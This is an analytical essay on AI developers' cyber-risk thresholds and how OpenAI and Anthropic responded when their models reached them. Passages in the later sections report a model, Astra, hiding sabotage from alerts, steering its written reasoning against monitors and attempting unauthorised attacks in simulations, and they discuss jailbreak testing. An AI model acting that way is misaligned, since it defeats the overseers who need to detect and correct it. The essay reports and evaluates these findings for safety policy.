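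Faster crime can easily pass the "net new" test. Read literally, the test would cover even an attack that cost $2,000 in 2021 and costs $1,900 with AI, because nobody could have done it for $1,900 before. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, but it sets no minimum improvement.

The severity criterion is the main reason ordinary crime is excluded. To reach 250,000 victims, attackers would need more than 600 campaigns the size of the one against PaperCut's customers. Faster crime could meet the criterion much sooner if it caused deaths or injuries. If delayed treatment gravely harmed ten patients at each of the 300 hospitals, the 3,000 victims would be enough to count as severe, though the same attack on 300 shops would fall far short.

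OpenAI doesn't say whether many small harms can add up to a severe one, or over what period. Its concern about a growing volume of existing attacks suggests that they can. But it also requires that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which suggests a sudden disaster. A steady rise in crime over five years, which many people who hold the acceleration view expect, might not meet that requirement.

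The five criteria also apply only when OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track. Once OpenAI tracks cyber capability, evaluators test what a model can do without having to show that it would cause $200 billion of damage. Severity matters again when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Safeguards could meet that standard and still let criminals get substantial help with smaller crimes. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many of these lesser harms.

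### Which baseline?

OpenAI is less clear about the baseline for cyber than for biology. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. The cyber threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks and gives no date. If attackers already use last year's model to get past a bottleneck, someone could argue that this year's model doesn't remove one, even if it would have looked alarming in 2021. The "net new" test mentions 2021, but only as an example, and OpenAI applies that test to the whole category.

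OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

There is a case for measuring a model's risk against what competitors already offer, because withholding a capability that criminals can get elsewhere protects few people. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study of twelve companies' policies, warns that this approach could let standards weaken across the industry.

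### A lower bar for legal purposes

OpenAI set out a second group of cyber levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident to which a model materially contributes. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least 200 times higher. WannaCry and NotPetya were costly enough to pass the lower threshold, but neither came near the higher one. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance would also pass the lower threshold if AI contributed materially, which is disputed.

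The top two of its three tiers closely follow High and Critical. The middle tier also requires that one type of attacker, "small organizations", gain substantial uplift. The lowest tier includes models that give material technical help with active attacks using known methods. One of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations, so much of the misuse that AI companies reported in 2025 could fit in this tier.

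### How other developers draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds have converged on two questions: whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an end-to-end attack by itself. The details differ a good deal. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and, for the other companies, the forum's undated summary. One threshold in the summary has no company name, but its place in the alphabetical list suggests that it is Google's.

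| Developer | Uplift or autonomy? | Attacker | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its main policy | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Not stated | Implied: harm without the model |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Autonomy: an automated end-to-end break-in | Not stated | A company-sized network with best-practice protection, such as all updates and multifactor authentication | Not stated |
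| Meta, Cyber 2 | Autonomy: automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days | Not stated | Popular, up-to-date software with good security | How quickly defenders can find and fix the flaws |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage from long-running scams at scale | Not stated | Individuals or companies | Not stated |
| Amazon | Uplift in finding valuable new flaws and automating exploits for them | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge | Not stated | Other publicly available research and tools |

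Several developers refer to well-protected targets, and Meta describes its targets most precisely. The imaginary hospital had not installed Monday's update, so it would not count as well protected under Meta's Cyber 1 threshold. A model that could rob thousands of such hospitals might stay below that threshold, although Murphy and Stone expect such slow organisations to suffer badly from AI-enabled attacks. Well-protected targets are a good test of new capability, but a less useful one for measuring how much harm faster attacks could do to everyone else.

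Meta's Cyber 3 threshold, by contrast, addresses the risk of faster crime. It covers large-scale fraud and doesn't require any hacking. Meta and OpenAI therefore treat AI-assisted scams quite differently, even though OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria.

Amazon is the only company in the table that specifies both an attacker and a baseline. Its baseline will keep moving, because every powerful model released for download adds to the publicly available tools. A new Amazon model could be far more useful to attackers than anything available in 2021 and still offer little uplift over models released the month before. It is also unclear whether "publicly available" includes services that criminals rent to one another.

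Google's wording comes closest to setting a limit on risk itself. To apply it strictly, someone would have to estimate how many attacks a model would add and how much damage they would do, as SaferAI tried to do.

Most of these companies pay more attention to weak attackers than to strong ones. Microsoft is an exception because its Critical level also covers a model that helps well-resourced experts carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. The forum concedes that frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled groups, though these groups may be able to do the most harm. That looks like a serious gap, because most of the attackers who gained a lot from AI in 2026 already had technical skill. The forum also leaves open how to compare a small gain for many novices with a large gain for one attacker, and much of the disagreement between the two views is about that comparison.

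### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI's trial version had four levels of cyber risk, and in April 2025 the company removed two and rewrote the others.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Meaningful help only with tasks such as translation and data analysis | Removed |
| Medium | Makes attackers more productive at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Removed |
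| High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out a detailed attack plan from start to finish | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks |
| Critical | Builds zero-day exploits across all software projects, or devises and carries out new strategies | Builds zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new strategies |

The Medium level was the simplest version of the acceleration view and included a suggested figure for the speedup. OpenAI dropped the level because it did not affect decisions. The company could release a model rated Medium without further safeguards. Speed still matters at the High level, but only if it removes a bottleneck, and OpenAI no longer gives a figure for how much speed is enough.

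OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds became easier to reach in some respects. In 2023, its example of a high-value exploit was taking over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. The 2025 phrase "operationally relevant" could cover much more ordinary flaws, including the hospital's missing password check. Reaching Critical through zero-days used to require exploits for all software, which a model might never achieve. OpenAI changed "all" to "many" in the threshold, but the accompanying explanation still refers to exploits "for all software".

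The change from "all" to "many" mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, partly because of its exploits for one browser and one operating system. Those exploits would probably not have qualified Astra under the 2023 wording. OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many".

In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a future task when it was published in August. By then the company already suspected that Astra had reached Critical. The September announcement used the 2025 definition unchanged.

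In October 2024, by contrast, Anthropic (2024) reserved stricter safeguards for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or do AI research autonomously. It set no formal threshold for cyber operations, which it said "require significant investigation", according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The forum nevertheless lists Anthropic's description of dangerous cyber operations alongside other companies' thresholds. That description covers models that significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks.

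Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The July 2026 version has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. It still has no threshold for cyber capability, although Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

The policy doesn't explain the omission, but Anthropic may think that even very costly cyberattacks fall short of catastrophe. It wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and the policy's examples of catastrophe are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

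Cyber is hard to separate from those risks, though. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that cyber was the biggest cause of change in Anthropic's risk report that month, even though it had no chapter or rating of its own. For example, a model that can break out of its test environment makes misalignment more dangerous. Anthropic also covers cyber offence in a separate framework that it published to comply with California's law.

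### Is the hospital "reasonably hardened"?

The hospital uses multifactor authentication but installed one update a few hours late. OpenAI does not say whether such a target is "reasonably hardened". That could determine whether a model that can rob the hospital reaches the company's High capability level by carrying out end-to-end attacks.

Amazon's "material uplift" threshold is just as open to interpretation. If a student finds one valuable flaw a year with public tools and two with a new model, one evaluator might call the uplift material because the number doubled, while another might dismiss it as one extra flaw.

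The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies that wrote the thresholds, acknowledges that words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave developers to decide how much uplift is acceptable. It also says the industry has no agreed meaning for a security "best practice".

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those industries have had decades to develop their rules. The study scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that adopted the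 best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so more specific commitments were possible.

Developers leave room for judgement for several reasons. Anthropic said in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that tests chosen beforehand could miss new dangers or be too cautious. It still says it can't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The forum adds that security keeps changing, so an ability that is advanced today may later be routine for defenders. Defenders also need many of the same abilities as attackers, so a threshold that is too low could deny them useful tools.

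Discretion can also make a company more careful. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A fixed cutoff score might have placed those models below the threshold. But outsiders can't count on this caution, because the same discretion would let a company decide that an inconvenient result falls just short of the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

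Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same difficulty would arise with any cyber threshold that depends on a word like "significant".

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, sets a much more precise threshold for models that can carry out damaging attacks autonomously at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Mythos Preview would probably have reached it by April 2026, given its perfect record on the UK AI Security Institute's tasks of at least that length.

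That precision also has drawbacks. A fixed test can soon become too easy, as the institute's did, and it may be a poor guide to attacks on a defended company. METR's template also includes a note that developers may want separate tiers for uplift, because this one measures only automation.

Developers could make their definitions more specific and still keep some room for judgement. Amazon describes the attacker it has in mind, Meta describes the target's defences, and OpenAI gives a date for its biological weapons baseline. None of them does all three for cyber.

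## What did developers do when models reached those levels?

OpenAI started preparing for its High level of cyber capability before it thought any model had reached that level. In December 2025 the company warned that its next models might reach it, because scores on its capture-the-flag puzzles had risen from 27 per cent to 76 per cent in three months. The rise suggested that OpenAI had only months to prepare.

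In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High, and GPT-5.4 soon followed. OpenAI had no firm proof that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a whole attack, but it could not rule this out. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used automated checks to block dangerous answers, and had investigators look for accounts to close.

The High level soon covered models of very different ability. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 per cent of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch, and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent. OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in July because the model had never built a complete exploit for well-protected software. OpenAI also added detectors that check this model's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse.

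On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts. OpenAI moved work on Astra into more isolated environments, encrypted the model, restricted access to it, and began monitoring its reasoning whenever it acted as an agent.

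Stronger evidence came over the next three weeks, most importantly Astra's exploits for a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But in August it paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a slowdown. On 18 August OpenAI said that many training and testing jobs were still on hold, including its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards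 for success. It restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns, and mentions the company's commitment to pause at the Critical level. But the pause may have had little to do with that commitment. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face break-in. It gave no dates for the pause, but it had discovered the break-in on 19 July, so the two weeks could have ended before it suspected that Astra was Critical.

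OpenAI outlined the required safeguards before release, in its statement of 1 September. They had to stop malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or running end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without permission.

These are aims, and OpenAI did not publish what would count as meeting either one. OpenAI says a longer internal report informed its leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. It kept some of that report secret because it could help attackers, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders unable to check the decision.

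Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when it settled those requirements internally. It had some security requirements by 7 August, because it was pausing work that failed to meet them. If those were enough, it did not have to halt. If the requirements were not properly specified until the statement of 1 September, some development continued for more than three weeks when it should have stopped. OpenAI could also argue that the promise applied only once it was sure Astra was Critical, but that would reward a company for taking longer to decide.

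### What Astra's safeguards block

Most users get a version of Astra that gives little help with exploits. When OpenAI asked the model for proof-of-concept exploits, it completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders.

Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hostile cyber prompts meant to trick models, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's attacking software designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But the test left out the automated checks that a real attacker would also have to get past. Four outside teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own search found some jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has taken steps against them.

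The second requirement, catching harmful actions by the model itself, may be harder to meet. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra controls what it writes there much better than its predecessor. When testers told the models to change the style or content of their reasoning, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent, for reasoning of similar length. When told to carry out sabotage and hide it, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that summons security staff, but a specialised monitor that saw its actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI has therefore released its most dangerous model for cyber while one of its safeguards, reading the model's reasoning, is getting weaker, though it reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave unprompted.

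### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though its main safety policy has no threshold for cyber capability. On 7 April it gave the model to a group of companies and open-source organisations instead of the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and wanted the makers of important software to find its flaws first.

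*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, one of the partners, found 2,000 flaws in its systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. The partners' figures are hard to check because most of the flaws are in their own code.

Anthropic's separate search of open-source software is better documented. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They found that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were high or critical. Reviewers had agreed with the model more often in Anthropic's smaller sample from April, when they gave the same rating 89 per cent of the time.

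Fixing the flaws has been much slower. The table compares Anthropic's public count from 22 May, quoted in a post on the security site Openwall (2026), with the count Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

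The number of flaws still open tripled even though the share fixed doubled. In May, Anthropic explained the low share partly by saying that maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before details become public. That can't explain the November figure, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later.

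But some of the reported flaws may not be real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. It also relies partly on its own searches to find fixes that maintainers make quietly. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company had also counted many flaws twice before November and has since removed the duplicates.

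The main problem seems to be a lack of people to fix the flaws. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Customers used Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was already public, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### How long did the head start last?

A comparable model was publicly available within about three weeks. On 30 April the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog (Willison, 2026) that the UK institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview remained stronger on some exploit-building tests, so defenders kept part of their lead for longer.

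The two companies also disagreed about whether such a release was safe. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with the safeguards it used for High models. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview, but it released such a model eighteen days later.

That model was Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with safeguards added for public use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's automated checks detect a request about hacking, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of request, and found none. The UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic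 doubts that anyone can completely rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day.

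Downloadable models are a bigger challenge to this approach because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July, according to the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model reached step 17 on average. The best downloadable model in June had reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. If this was UK AISI's 32-step range, as seems likely, Kimi K3 was still behind the first version of Mythos Preview, which averaged 22. Defenders therefore had at least three and a half months before a downloadable model came close, but most of the reported open-source flaws were still unfixed at the end of that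 period.

### Marketing, large firms and everyone else

Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details, that almost none of the flaws had fixes, and that journalists had repeated its claims uncritically. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. An early count by VulnCheck gave sceptics some support. It found 75 entries mentioning Anthropic on the official list of security flaws, of which 40 credited the company's researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing.

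Anthropic replies that publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, but its findings have become easier to check over time. By November they had received 230 entries on the official list and 503 advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub, though some flaws have both. That is good evidence that the programme finds real flaws, but it doesn't show whether another model could have found them. Schneier has a reasonable case that one could. His case is weaker if he means building exploits, where Mythos Preview scored well ahead of earlier models on independent benchmarks.

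OpenAI's warning about Astra was also good publicity, since it told the world that a very powerful model was coming. The company may still have been sincerely worried, and it did make sacrifices. It delayed training, and by its own estimate, monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

Another objection is that Glasswing favoured large firms. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got a model that most of their competitors could not use. In Anthropic's defence, a vast number of other organisations depend on these companies' software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw, a hospital that uses its software gets the fix too, once it installs the update. Anthropic's spending is harder to defend. It offered up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, but the main shortage turned out to be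 of people to check and fix flaws. Free use can help maintainers write fixes, but someone still has to review them.

Most defenders got nothing directly from Glasswing at first. Anthropic has since added other ways to get access, and in October it expanded its programme for verified security professionals to three levels. OpenAI lets organisations and individuals apply for Daybreak. Both companies admit that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. Some of this blocking is unavoidable, because a defender who wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous needs the same exploit as an attacker. Wider access would do little for organisations like the hospital, which mainly need staff to install updates.

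### Did developers act on crime or on tests?

Test results drove nearly all of these decisions. OpenAI responded to puzzle scores in December and to Astra's exploits in August, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it found in testing. Neither company cited a rise in crime as its reason. The Hugging Face break-in is a partial exception, because it was a real attack and led OpenAI to pause training, but no criminal was behind it.

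Tests were the only evidence available in time, because nobody can observe crimes committed with an unreleased model, so relying on them doesn't show that the companies think new capability is more harmful than faster crime. The harms they chose to guard against are better evidence of what they think. For Astra, OpenAI studied three catastrophes: a worm that spreads through widely used software, an attack on industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. All three are rare, large harms of the kind that worry people who hold the new-capability view. Outside its trusted programme, OpenAI also restricts exploits that combine several flaws, as well as large-scale searches for flaws, but it leaves most AI-assisted fraud to its ordinary usage rules.

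There is still little evidence from after the releases. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable in the cases it reported in September, but the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about two months by the end of August. The clearest evidence on Astra comes from AISI simulations, in which it attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

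A long period without known attacks could mean that the safeguards work, that attackers don't need the strongest models, or that nobody has noticed the attacks. The PaperCut campaign in August is some evidence for the second explanation. Its operator used a cheap model that anyone can download, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have stopped the campaign by restricting its own models.
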